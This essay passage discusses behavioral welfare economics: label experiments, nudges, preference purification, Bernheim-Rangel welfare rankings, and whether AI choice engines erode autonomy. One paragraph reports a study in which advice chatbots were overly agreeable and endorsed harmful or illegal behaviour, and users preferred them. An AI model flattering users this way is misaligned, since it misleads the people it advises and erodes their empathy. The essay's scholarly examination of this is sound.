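In the notation of Allcott and colleagues, γ is a shopper's error without the label and τ is how much the label changes her valuation. *D*′ is the slope of demand, which is negative because people buy less when the price rises. In the simplest case, sellers charge no markup, there is no tax, the label does not affect prices, and nobody minds looking at it. The change in welfare per shopper is then approximately

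Δ*W* ≈ ½ *D*′ × (E[(γ + τ)²] − E[γ²]),

where E stands for the average across shoppers. In the drinks experiment, raising the price of a 12-pack by $1 would reduce its market share by about 14 percentage points, so *D*′ is −0.14. The label in the example raises the average squared error from 2 to 2.5, and would therefore cost about 3.5 cents per shopper.

The real fuel-economy labels had a similar problem. They reduced what people would pay for the less efficient car by an average of $59 a year, which was a change in the right direction. But the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of $174, and had no clear relation to the size of the person's mistake. If the labels had affected everyone equally, they would have raised welfare by $4.36 per car per year, counting the benefit to the climate. Because the effects were uneven, the labels instead lowered welfare by 7 cents per car per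 year.

The drink labels slightly increased welfare in a market without a soda tax, even though they had more effect on people with smaller biases. The graphic warnings were especially badly targeted, since people who said they "definitely" drank sugary drinks more often than they should responded just over a third as much as everyone else.

Sunstein counts it against graphic warnings that people would pay a dollar to avoid them. That figure comes from this experiment, where it was the average answer to a hypothetical question about a 12-pack with the warnings printed on the containers. People said they would pay about $2 to have a plain nutrition label. The researchers left these answers out of their main welfare estimates. Including them would turn the graphic warnings into a large loss and the nutrition labels into a large gain, so the result depends heavily on how much weight hypothetical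 answers should get.

The average effect of a label matters even less when a soda tax already offsets the average error. Because a single tax rate can't fit everyone, a label can still help, but only by making people's errors more alike. In both experiments the labels made errors less alike, so the researchers estimated that adding labels to a well-chosen tax would reduce welfare.

Sunstein prefers personalized choice engines to nudges aimed at everyone because of uneven effects like these. The energy study supports him. Allcott and Kessler estimated that using an algorithm to predict which households should get reports would double the welfare gain. Letting people sign up would help much less, because too few would do so.

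The car experiment is less encouraging. One of its labels showed each driver's annual fuel costs, based on her mileage and the price she paid for gas, but its effects were statistically indistinguishable from those of the standard labels. People who give little attention to fuel costs may also give little attention to a label about them, even a personalized one. A choice engine that puts the best car at the top of the list might be harder to ignore, but the experiment did not test that.

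### How people say they feel

Some economists measure welfare by asking people about their moods or their satisfaction with life. Bernheim and Taubinsky describe a case in which this approach and one based on people's choices give opposite answers. A man pays an extra $100 in tax and assumes the government will waste it. The money actually goes to families who lost their homes in a flood, a cause he would gladly have supported, but he never finds out. A survey of his mood would show that the tax made him worse off. If researchers asked what he would have chosen if he had known, they would conclude that he was better off. Bernheim and Taubinsky find neither answer entirely satisfactory, since the first approach counts a happy delusion as a benefit and the second ignores his real annoyance.

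Surveys are useful for studying personal advice because researchers often have no price to observe and cannot calculate the best choice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Participants answered questions about their mood, anxiety, depression and general well-being before the conversation, just after it, and two to three weeks later.

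About 75 percent of those who discussed a personal issue later said they had followed the AI's advice. Right after the conversation, their well-being was slightly lower than that of people who had talked about hobbies, but by the follow-up there was no difference. People whose chatbot had access to their personal details did somewhat better than those whose chatbot did not, but no better than the hobby group. Personalization seems to have helped a little, perhaps by making it less unpleasant to discuss a problem.

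The trial suggests that a high rate of people following a recommendation is poor evidence that it improved their lives. It does not show that the advice was useless, because the control group also talked to a chatbot, and about 60 percent of them reported following its advice. Three weeks may also be too short for a career change or a repaired friendship to make someone happier.

The measured effect also depends on when people are asked. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment comparing AI that sought a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one. People's mood was about 2.5 percentage points more positive with the relationship-seeking AI, but the difference shrank over repeated sessions, and the relationship-seeking AI did not improve psychological or social health. A company that surveyed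 users only after each chat would have had good reason to choose the relationship-seeking version.

### Clicks, watch time and ratings

Most AI recommendations come from recommender systems, the software that chooses videos, posts and products for each user. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) says that developers mainly evaluate these systems by how accurately they predict behavior such as clicks, and treat that behavior as the truth about what satisfies users. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) says that systems also combine signals from many people, such as upvotes and watch time, to decide what to show someone else.

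In *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech Platforms* (2025), the economists Victoria Sgarro and Madhav Tipu Ramachandran trace this practice to the traditional economic view that people's choices reveal what is best for them. Applied to YouTube, they explain, this view implies that a person who spends an hour watching videos must want to, and that what she wants is what's good for her. But someone scrolling through a feed may not think that scrolling belongs in a good life. He may also be acting on false beliefs, or on tastes that the platform helped to form.

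Watch time resembles willingness to pay, but measured in minutes instead of dollars. The households in the energy study, however, had received the reports for a year before they considered whether they wanted more. Someone watching a video decides only whether to watch the next one, and may never consider whether the whole evening was worth it.

In *Like It or Not* (2026), the philosophers Donal Khosrowi and Lukas Beck examine the common claim that recommender systems estimate people's preferences and use them to find good items. They point out that this is a moral justification as well as a technical description, because it assumes that satisfying people's preferences makes them better off. To defend it, researchers would have to explain which preferences matter for welfare and how choices reveal them. Khosrowi and Beck argue that researchers in the field mostly have no clear theory of this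 and allude to old economic theories that behavioral science and philosophy have since undermined. They therefore question whether recommender systems have real information about the preferences that matter for welfare, and call for work across disciplines to provide a better foundation.

A person may still click on the film she would have chosen after careful thought. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no adequate account of when this happens. Economists who study nudges have not fully solved this problem either, but the best of their studies state the assumptions that connect choices to welfare. Stated assumptions are easier to challenge than a click-through rate used without any explanation of why it should measure welfare. For example, a critic can ask whether receiving energy reports for a year really makes a household a good judge of them.

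User ratings are an alternative measure that at least requires people to form an opinion, but people can be satisfied with something that serves them badly. In a *Science* study summarized by Stanford (2026), computer scientists found that chatbots giving advice on personal conflicts were overly agreeable and often endorsed even harmful or illegal behavior. Users became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet they preferred the agreeable AI. A developer who relied on their ratings would make the chatbot even more agreeable. Sgarro and Ramachandran add that satisfaction scores can hide disadvantages, because someone who has adapted to poor internet access may report being as content as someone with a good connection.

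A company that recommends cars to buyers would know how many customers chose the car marked "Best For You," but this is much the same kind of evidence as a click. It could learn more by withholding the recommendation from a random group of buyers and comparing the two groups a year later, after they had driven their cars and paid for fuel. It could also ask buyers who got a recommendation how much they would pay to have the engine's help with their next car, or to avoid it.

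## Who decides what counts as a bias

To work out what a person would choose if she were informed and unbiased, an adviser first has to decide which parts of her actual choice were errors. The car buyer who refused the hybrid may have given up $4,000 through present bias, or she may have valued the other car's performance at $4,500, in which case she made no mistake. Nobody could tell which from the purchase alone.

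Watching someone make more choices might not reveal what would make them happier. Bernheim (2008), in a lecture titled *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes a man who can split a sum of money with a partner or keep it all, and who splits it to avoid feeling guilty. He might be happier if someone else decided that he would keep it all, because he would then have the money without the guilt. Letting him delegate the decision wouldn't reveal this, since he would feel responsible for delegating it.

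Bernheim gives a formula for this kind of case. If the man picks option *x*, his well-being is

*u* = *f*(*x*) − α[*G* − *g*(*x*)].

Here *g*(*x*) is how virtuous the option is, *G* is the virtue of the best option he could have picked, α is how much guilt bothers him, and *f*(*x*) is everything else he gets from the option. If α is large enough, he always picks the most virtuous option, so he never feels guilty and his well-being is just *f*(*x*). An observer can then learn about *g* from his choices, but nothing about *f*. To infer his well-being from his choices, the observer has to add assumptions that the choices cannot test.

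### The rational agent inside the person

Many behavioral economists assume that people have consistent preferences underneath their errors. They treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes, reconstruct what she would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly, and judge her welfare by those reconstructed preferences. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this method preference purification.

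Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside each person. The agent knows what it wants, and human psychology is a shell around it that supplies bad information, miscalculates and fails to carry out decisions. Economists who purify preferences try to work out what the inner agent wants, but they offer no psychological account of that agent.

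In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it back. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. Both groups would leave with either a mug or some cash, so it is hard to see a good reason for the difference. But we still can't tell whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and the students may never have had a "true" value for the mug.

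Thaler and Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues apply this description literally by imagining SuperReasoner, who has all four but otherwise has the tastes and feelings of an ordinary man named Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of the cake and the fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much good the fruit would do him, but unless there is a correct formula for trading enjoyment against health, he may still find that neither is better overall. He would then feel the same pull as Joe toward the more prominent dish, and he would violate no principle of reasoning by giving in to it. In that case, a cafeteria manager could not arrange the food according to what Joe would choose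 if he had all four, because that choice would depend on the arrangement.

Economists could reply that the inner agent is the slow, reflective part of the mind, which psychologists often contrast with a fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues answer that the reflective part evolved later and seems to help the automatic part with hard problems, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete set of consistent preferences of its own.

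They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When suppliers sell the same energy under different tariffs, a household that pays more than necessary for the amount it uses has made a mistake, because nearly everyone would rather pay less. Working out what the hybrid would save in fuel is a similar problem, but deciding how much a dollar saved in eight years should matter today is closer to valuing the mug.

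*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing how people reason from whether their attitudes are coherent. If purifying preferences only means making them coherent, it doesn't require an inner agent. This answers the complaint about psychology, but there may be several ways to make Joe's preferences coherent, one favoring cake and another favoring fruit, and someone still has to choose between them. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* argues that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, so it gives up purified preferences altogether and proposes a different standard for judging when people choose badly.

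### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein wrote in *Nudge* that they wanted to make people better off "as judged by themselves", which seems to let the chooser set the standard. Sugden (2016) argued in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* that the phrase has two meanings and that Thaler and Sunstein switch between them.

In Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge*, the phrase "as judged by themselves" sometimes refers to the judgment of people who know they are failing to control themselves. Thaler's dinner guests, for example, thanked him for taking away a bowl of cashews that was spoiling their appetites. At other times the phrase refers to what people would think if they made no errors, whether or not they actually think it. Sugden imagines Bill, who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and believes he eats sensibly. An expert might conclude that Bill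 has ignored the evidence, but before his heart attack, Bill himself would not call his diet a mistake. Sugden also objects to the book's treatment of obesity. Thaler and Sunstein don't identify an error in overweight Americans' reasoning, but infer from how many are overweight that many of them must be choosing badly.

Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, replied that the phrase is meant to limit what paternalists may do, not to rebut the charge of paternalism, which he and Thaler accept. He thinks it works well for people who already have a clear aim, such as a heart patient who wants to take his pills, forgets, and is glad to get text messages from his doctor. It also works for people who admit to a self-control problem, such as a smoker who has tried to quit.

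Sunstein found other cases harder. Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap Bronze health plan and doesn't want to switch, but she would have preferred the more expensive Gold plan if that had been the default. Thomas is unsure about an operation and has it because his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing. He would have refused if the doctor had advised against it and stressed what he could lose by going ahead. Both will approve of whatever they were nudged into, so their approval can't be used to decide between nudges. Sunstein concedes that in such cases there is "no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", which could mean investigating people's welfare directly or looking at what informed people select when they choose actively. He maintains that people's own judgments still rule some nudges out. If a cafeteria moves the salads to the front and a customer who eats one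 dislikes it, the nudge has failed by her standards.

In his rejoinder, *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), Sugden doubted that Thomas's approval would last. Shortly before the operation, Thomas might read a medical website that dwells on the risks, and wish he had refused. His judgment depends on how the options are presented, so a doctor cannot use it to decide how to present them. This seems right, and Sunstein has already conceded most of it. An adviser who investigates Thomas's welfare directly needs a view of what is good for Thomas that doesn't come from him.

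The two men also disagreed about how many people are in the easier group, those with self-control problems. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70 percent agreed that they had an issue of self-control, "whether large or small". Sugden replied that this was a very low threshold and that the question, which began "Many people believe", was itself a nudge. He suggested counting how many people use tools to restrain themselves, such as the button that lets online gamblers lock their own accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used the button to lock about 3,000 accounts a week. That is a small share of users, although a gambler can have a serious problem and still not press the button.

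### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to avoid the question of what people really want. They take all the choices a person makes in different settings and discard those that rest on a misunderstanding of the options. They rank one option above another only if, in the remaining choices, she never picks the second when the first is available. If those choices conflict, they leave the options unranked.

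They describe each choice situation as a pair (*X*, *d*). *X* is the set of options, and *d* is a feature of the setting, such as which option is the default, that may affect her choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to her welfare. The statement *x P\* y* means that, in the situations that count, she never chooses *y* when *x* is available.

To justify discarding a choice, an analyst needs evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose a man picks one treatment when he hears both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or he is blind, the choice he made after hearing both descriptions is the better guide. Bernheim and Rangel also mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the street. We can see that these pedestrians have misjudged the situation without a theory of their deepest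 desires. Often a simple test of what someone knows would be enough to reveal such a mistake.

The method has less to offer when people understand their options and still choose inconsistently. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen had workers choose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even for delivery at the same hour. Suppose one worker chooses like this:

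| Time of choice | Apple or chocolate | Apple or crackers | Chocolate or crackers | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After lunch | Apple | Apple | Chocolate | Apple |
| Late afternoon | Chocolate | Apple | Chocolate | Chocolate |

She never takes the crackers when she could have something else, so both the apple and the chocolate rank above them. But the apple and the chocolate are unranked relative to each other, because she sometimes picks the apple over the chocolate and sometimes the reverse. If she had mistaken the chocolate for a granola bar that afternoon, an analyst could discard her afternoon choices, and the apple would rank first. Hunger alone would not justify discarding them, because being hungry doesn't mean she misunderstood her options.

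As with Norman's lunch orders, people could disagree about whether hunger or a full stomach distorts the worker's judgment. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar dispute over choices made in advance and choices made on the spot, and conclude that choice patterns alone cannot settle it. Asking the worker which of her choices should count wouldn't settle her case either, because she would have to answer at a particular time of day, and her answer would be one more choice to add to the table.

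The method's strength is that it never overrules a choice that the analyst has agreed to count. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that its rankings cannot run in a circle, with *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*. But the method often gives little advice. A car buyer might understand the fuel figures perfectly and pick the gasoline car today, yet pick the hybrid if she were ordering for next year. The two cars would be unranked, and an engine that followed the method could not mark either one "Best For You". Sunstein's correction for present bias goes further than the method allows, unless someone first decides that today's choice doesn't count.

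The analyst also has to make judgments before applying the method, such as which options count as the same. If he treats "chocolate chosen when hungry" and "chocolate chosen after lunch" as different options, the worker's choices never conflict, but they give the analyst almost no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel admit that analysts may make these judgments differently. They ask analysts to state which choices they are discarding and, where possible, to give objective grounds for doing so.

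### Whether an ideal advisor could settle it

In Railton's version of the informed chooser, a fully informed self advises the actual one. On this view, the worker could resolve such conflicts by following whatever her better-informed self would want for her. Philosophers have questioned whether there is any single thing this advisor would want, and whether the worker would have reason to follow its advice.

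In *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988), J. David Velleman objects that the same facts can move a person differently depending on whether she meets them in words, in pictures or as a story. The advisor's informed desires may therefore depend on the form the information takes, so somebody has to choose the form. Thomas has the same difficulty with his operation, and more facts would not remove it.

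Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. To compare lives fairly, the advisor must know what each is like from the inside, but some lives are partly shaped by not knowing about the alternatives. Someone who remembers life in a big city cannot experience a sheltered religious upbringing as a child who has known nothing else does. The advisor could perhaps live each life in turn, forgetting each before the next, and recover all the memories at the end, but it is unclear how she could absorb so many lives at once, or why we should trust her reaction if she did.

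Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) explains in a review. Rosati asks us to compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. A person needs a certain kind of character to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to change character so readily that she would have no personality of her own from which to prefer one.

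Rosati's other objection is that a person may not care what her advisor wants. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to understand how the friends feel, which takes empathy that the woman lacks, and so may want her to stop. But that may not give the woman a reason to stop. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of himself craves it. Rosati thinks that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about.

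Norlin thinks Rosati shows that an ideal advisor is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He also points out that her arguments apply to advisors who know everything about a person's options. An advisor who knew only as much as the person herself could learn would avoid most of the difficulty. Rosati also says that people have ideals about who they want to be, which may conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers this by counting those ideals among the motives that the advisor starts from.

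Even a modest advisor has difficulty when a choice would change the person's standards. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives the example of a woman deciding whether to marry. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and wish she had stayed single, but if she stays single, she will have less exacting standards and wish she had married. Her preference depends on which life she chooses, so it gives no stable answer about which is better.

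The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks our desires determine what is good for us should idealize those desires at all. We put fresh batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Enoch suspects that philosophers who idealize desires are likewise assuming a right answer that doesn't depend on desire. Despite his earlier criticism, Sobel defends idealizing in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), arguing that its purpose is to give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. In a fair test of ice cream flavors, tasters cleanse their palates between samples so that they taste each flavor properly, and nobody has to know in advance which flavor ought to win.

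Sobel's defense supports telling the car buyer what fuel will cost her and helping her imagine paying for it. It gives less support to correcting for present bias, since she may picture the next ten years accurately and still care less about them than about the present.

These philosophical objections matter less for cars than for marriages or careers. A car rarely changes a person so much that she judges it by new standards, and an adviser can compare two cars without comparing whole lives.

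### Whether the engine writes the standard

In the Cosmos Institute essay, McCord asks who decides whether something is a bias or a preference, or whether a lapse of self-control is really a legitimate concern for the present. He answers that the choice engine "necessarily" decides. The system then constructs what the person takes to be her true wishes, and he expects her actual wishes to drift toward that construction over time.

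McCord is right that the standard doesn't come ready-made, but the engine doesn't have to be its source. A program that counts every dollar of fuel savings in full is applying a rule that a programmer, a company or a regulator chose. The manager who arranges the cafeteria faces the same question without any AI. McCord's description fits language models better. A model can recommend a car even if nobody specified how it should treat present bias, and how it does so may be a by-product of training that nobody chose.

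One answer to McCord is that researchers can test for biases, so an engine's designers don't have to declare them. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that a few questions can show whether a buyer overlooked fuel costs. If she did, that is evidence of an error that doesn't depend on the designers' idea of a good life. Sunstein adds that in many standard cases a nudge changes the choices of only biased or uninformed people, which is some evidence that it corrects mistakes. But he also describes Gretchen, who has no bias and still switches to salad when her cafeteria moves it to the front. Questions about fuel costs also can't establish whether a buyer cares too little about the future.

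An engine can also let people state their aims, as a driver enters a destination into a GPS device. A buyer who told the engine that the gasoline car's performance was worth $4,500 to her would supply a fact that her purchase does not reveal, and the engine should then recommend that car. Sugden objects to Sunstein's description of a GPS as paternalistic, since on that view every mechanic and gardener we hire would be a paternalist too. His objection helps the defenders of choice engines, because an engine that asks what the buyer's aims are and whether she wants help with present bias is more like a hired expert than something that sets her goals without telling her.

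This works less well for someone like Mary, who has no settled view about health plans before she sees the default. She would have to form one while answering the engine's questions, and her answers could depend on the wording, just as the price students put on the mug depended on whether they were selling it. In her case, McCord's worry has some merit even if the engine asks politely.

The company that runs an engine could publish its rules, much as Bernheim and Rangel want economists to state which choices they discard. They also suggest checking how much the conclusions change when a disputed choice is put back. Similarly, an engine that recommends cars could show buyers how much weight it gives to future savings and let them change it. A buyer who counted each dollar of future savings as 40 cents would see the gasoline car move to the top. A language model may have no such rule to publish,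 but outsiders can still change one detail of a question and compare the answers, as the economists who studied AI financial advice did with the user's sex.

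## Why a welfare score cannot show whose judgment produced the result

McCord objects that Sunstein's tests of welfare and freedom of choice cannot distinguish a buyer who judged for herself from one who took a choice engine's advice. This objection would remain even if economists and philosophers agreed on what counts as a bias, and the engine could reliably find the car that an informed, unbiased version of each buyer would pick. Whether he is right about the tests is a question of logic that an example with two imaginary buyers can answer, but it is harder to settle whether the difference matters.

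### Two buyers, one score

Ana and Ruth have the same tastes, budget and commute. Both visit a website that lists twelve cars and marks a hybrid "Best For You". Ana ignores the label, estimates what each car would cost her in fuel, test-drives three of them, thinks about how much she would miss a stronger engine, and chooses the hybrid. Ruth sees the label and orders the hybrid within five minutes. She never considers how much future savings matter to her compared with performance, because the website's recommendation was already based on an assumed answer.

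As in the earlier car example, the hybrid leaves each of them $4,000 better off than the gasoline car would have.

| | Ana | Ruth | Counts toward the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car bought | Hybrid | Hybrid | Yes |
| Gain over the gasoline car | $4,000 | $4,000 | Yes |
| Cars to choose from | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| Effort needed to refuse the recommendation | One click | One click | Yes |
| Who compared the cars | Ana | The engine | No |
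| Who decided how much future savings matter | Ana | The engine | No |

If a verdict on each purchase depends only on how it turned out and what else the buyer could have done, it has the form

score = *S*(outcome, options).

Ana and Ruth have the same outcome and the same options, so they must get the same score, whether *S* measures dollars, pleasure or satisfied preferences, and however much weight it gives to freedom of choice. The score therefore cannot show whose judgment produced the outcome.

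In practice the outcomes would rarely be identical. Ana gave up a weekend, which would leave her worse off than Ruth unless she enjoyed it. Ana also learned things that might help her buy her next car. To keep the outcomes equal, suppose that Ana enjoyed the weekend enough to make up for the lost time, and that neither woman will ever buy another car.

Sunstein asks how people choose because choices made under good conditions are better evidence of what is good for them. Ana's purchase gives an adviser some reason to think that the hybrid suits drivers like her, while Ruth's click gives him almost none. But this evidence matters only for estimating welfare. Once it is clear that the hybrid was the best car for both women, how each of them chose it no longer affects the verdict.

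Sunstein also objects to some kinds of influence even when they serve good ends. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* quotes his 2016 book *The Ethics of Influence*, where he writes that officials owe citizens transparency and should avoid manipulation. He therefore considers transparency and manipulation as well as outcomes and options. These additional criteria don't distinguish Ana's case from Ruth's, however, because the website was open about what it was doing and manipulated neither of them.

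Economists have had little reason to record who judged the options, because they usually assume that the person who chooses is also the person whose welfare is at stake. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on markets in which advanced AI systems act for people, points out that this assumption fails when people delegate their choices. Ruth, for example, will drive a hybrid that the recommendation engine largely chose.

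Anyone who wants to give the two women different scores can add a third input for how each choice was made, or count "having chosen it herself" as part of the outcome, as some theories of welfare do. A preference theorist can count it for people who want to choose for themselves. If Ana cares about picking her own car, she got something she wanted in addition to the hybrid. But if Ruth has no such wish, she got everything she wanted, so the preference theorist has no grounds for saying she missed out.

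### Agency and autonomy

In the Cosmos Institute essay, McCord explains the tie by saying that Sunstein measures agency (getting what one wants) but not autonomy (setting one's own standards of comparison). McCord treats these as two axes and places both of Sunstein's tests on the agency axis, because outcomes are what a person gets and options are what she could have got. Together, the two axes give four kinds of buyer.

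| | Her own judgment sets the standards | Someone else's judgment sets them |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the car she wants | Ana | Ruth |
| Does not get it | A buyer who has worked out that she wants the hybrid but can't get a loan | A buyer who wants whatever an advertisement told her to want, and can't afford it |

McCord expects choice engines to move people into Ruth's position. He thinks this is easy to overlook because the system appears to be working as intended. If autonomy means freedom of choice, as it does for Sunstein, Ruth has kept all of her autonomy.

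Putting welfare and freedom of choice on a single axis is a simplification. A government that banned every high-fee pension plan might make people richer but give them fewer options, which Sunstein treats as a conflict between two goods. Giving welfare, freedom of choice and autonomy separate axes would be more accurate. McCord's argument would still hold, because Ana and Ruth have the same welfare and the same freedom of choice, and would differ only in autonomy.

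McCord's account of autonomy is less settled than the diagram suggests. He defines autonomy by who sets the standards, but he also faults the buyer who loses it for not weighing the tradeoffs or struggling with uncertainty. A third buyer, Carla, tells the engine to count a dollar of future savings as a full dollar, favor quiet cars and ignore styling, then buys whatever it ranks first. By McCord's definition she keeps her autonomy because she set the standards, but she exercises much less judgment than Ana did because she leaves the comparison to the engine. She also ends up with the hybrid and the same score.

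To distinguish the three women, an observer would have to look at how each reached her decision. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for AI that behaves like a person, makes this point about users of such systems. It is about whether a user's decision is her own, which is different from whether her beliefs are accurate, and it warns that "surface consent" is no evidence that she is deciding for herself. It proposes asking whether alternatives were really available, whether her reasons were her own and whether she could disagree. Sunstein's test of freedom covers the alternatives and much of the ability to disagree, but it omits whether the reasons were her own, the only one of these questions on which Ana and Ruth differ.

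### Losses that come later

McCord gives two kinds of reasons to worry about Ruth. One concerns what will happen to her if she keeps choosing this way. He grants that relying on the engine for a single car would have a trivial effect. But he expects long reliance to weaken her judgment, making it more sensible to defer to the engine, which would weaken her judgment further. She would also find it hard to notice if the engine began to serve someone else's interests.

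How much skill people actually lose this way is an empirical question, but any such loss could lower Ruth's welfare by Sunstein's own standard. Drop the assumption that the two women never buy another car. Suppose that without an engine, Ana would lose $500 on her next car through poor judgment, while Ruth, after years of relying on the engine, would lose $3,000. With a good engine, neither would lose anything. If *q* is the chance that a good engine is unavailable when they need it, Ruth's expected extra loss is

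*q* × ($3,000 − $500).

This comes to $500 at a 20 percent chance, but only $50 at 2 percent. An analyst who looked beyond the first purchase could subtract that amount from Ruth's score to break the tie.

McCord writes that every point in this cycle would count as a success under Sunstein's framework. That is true if someone scores each purchase on the day it is made, but welfare economists don't have to score purchases that way. If Ruth enjoys the convenience now and overlooks what it will do to her judgment, the later loss is what Sunstein calls an internality. A choice engine designed to reduce internalities should count the effects of its own advice, and might sometimes leave her to work things out for herself.

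In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Philipp Koralus applies similar reasoning to pensions. He points out that for much of the twentieth century, many employees could expect a pension based on their final salary, so it was reasonable to take what the employer offered without much thought. After pension systems changed, the same habit served people badly because they now had to plan. Today's default plans often put savings into index funds, which could also become a poor choice if the economy changes again. Koralus therefore thinks we should ask how a default affects people's ability to adapt, as well as whether it suits them now. This is a strong argument for judging defaults over a longer period, but it is still about welfare, since people who can't adapt will end up worse off.

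Some of the losses would fall on other people. If Ruth and millions of others stopped comparing cars, they would produce less of the knowledge that McCord, following Hayek, thinks comes from choosing. Manufacturers might then learn less about what drivers value, and Ana might have fewer good cars to choose from. A welfare score could also include this loss, which an economist would call an externality, though it would be hard to estimate.

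A longer horizon makes the score more accurate but doesn't change its form. Two people could have the same outcomes and options throughout their lives even if one always judged for herself and the other always followed an engine. Their lifetime scores would be equal for the same reason that Ana's and Ruth's scores for one car were equal.

### An engine that never fails

Suppose *q* is zero, so the engine always works, will always be available and serves only Ruth. Her weakened judgment then does her no harm, because she will never need it. Suppose also that nobody else is harmed. If Ruth is still missing something important, judging for herself must matter apart from its results.

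McCord appears to think that it does, relying on Mill's argument that people exercise and develop their judgment only by choosing. This could mean that good judgment is worth having even if a person never needs it, or that using it is part of living well. These ideas differ, since a retired car reviewer who took the engine's advice out of laziness would have excellent judgment without using it.

We can test whether such things matter in themselves by imagining a case in which everything else goes well. In *The Experience Machine*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) described a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. A person floating in a tank, with electrodes attached to her brain, would think and feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, and would not know she was in the tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded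 that something matters to us besides how our lives feel. He suggested that we want to actually do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to be in contact with something deeper than a world that people have made.

This is an argument against hedonism, and it does little to undermine Sunstein's view, since he also holds that purely hedonic accounts of welfare leave out things people legitimately care about. Ruth's situation also differs from that of someone in a tank, because her car and savings are real.

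Nozick then described a machine much closer to a choice engine. His "result machine" would produce in the world any result that a person would have produced herself. A novel would really exist, and a sick friend would really recover. Nozick still objected that the most disturbing thing about such machines is "their living of our lives for us", and suggested that we want to live our own lives, in contact with reality. In a 1989 version of the experience machine, he added that we want to choose actually and freely, and not just seem to.

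The comparison with Ruth is imperfect, because she still lives most of her life herself. The engine picked the car, but she drives it to work, takes her children to the beach in it and pays for the fuel. Nozick's worry would fit her better if an engine also chose her job, her friends and how she spent her evenings.

### How far the intuition can be trusted

Other philosophers later surveyed people about the experience machine, which Nozick had not done. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that Dan Weijers put Nozick's original question to 79 people and only 16 percent said they would plug in. This seems to confirm Nozick's guess, although people may have refused for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused seemed to ignore part of the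 story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

Another possible reason is status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Felipe de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by asking people to imagine that they had been living in a machine all along and to choose whether to leave it. 87 percent chose to stay when their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and half chose to stay when they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. He concluded that people's reluctance to plug in is no evidence that they value contact with reality.

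That conclusion is too strong. Each group had only about 24 people, and as Rowland points out, the reversed story has its own status quo bias, in favor of the machine. The difference between the prison and Monaco results also suggests that people were weighing how pleasant each life would be, since someone can value reality and still prefer a machine to a prison cell.

Weijers tried to remove status quo bias by asking what a stranger should do if he had already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Of 82 people, 54.5 percent recommended the machine, about 40 percentage points more than in Nozick's version. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes 12 points of that rise to neutralizing the status quo, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions. On these figures, status quo bias explains some of the resistance to the machine,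 but less than a third of the change.

Real relationships seem to explain more. In a newer version of Nozick's question, Weijers found that 42 percent of 140 people thought accepting a place in a machine would be best for them. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all accepted places in separate machines, and 68 percent of them said they should accept. Both groups read that they would still feel as if they were making autonomous decisions, although they would not really be doing the things they experienced. Many accepted this in exchange for a more enjoyable life. This is only weak evidence against McCord's view, because the offer combined the loss of real choices with the loss of everything else that is real.

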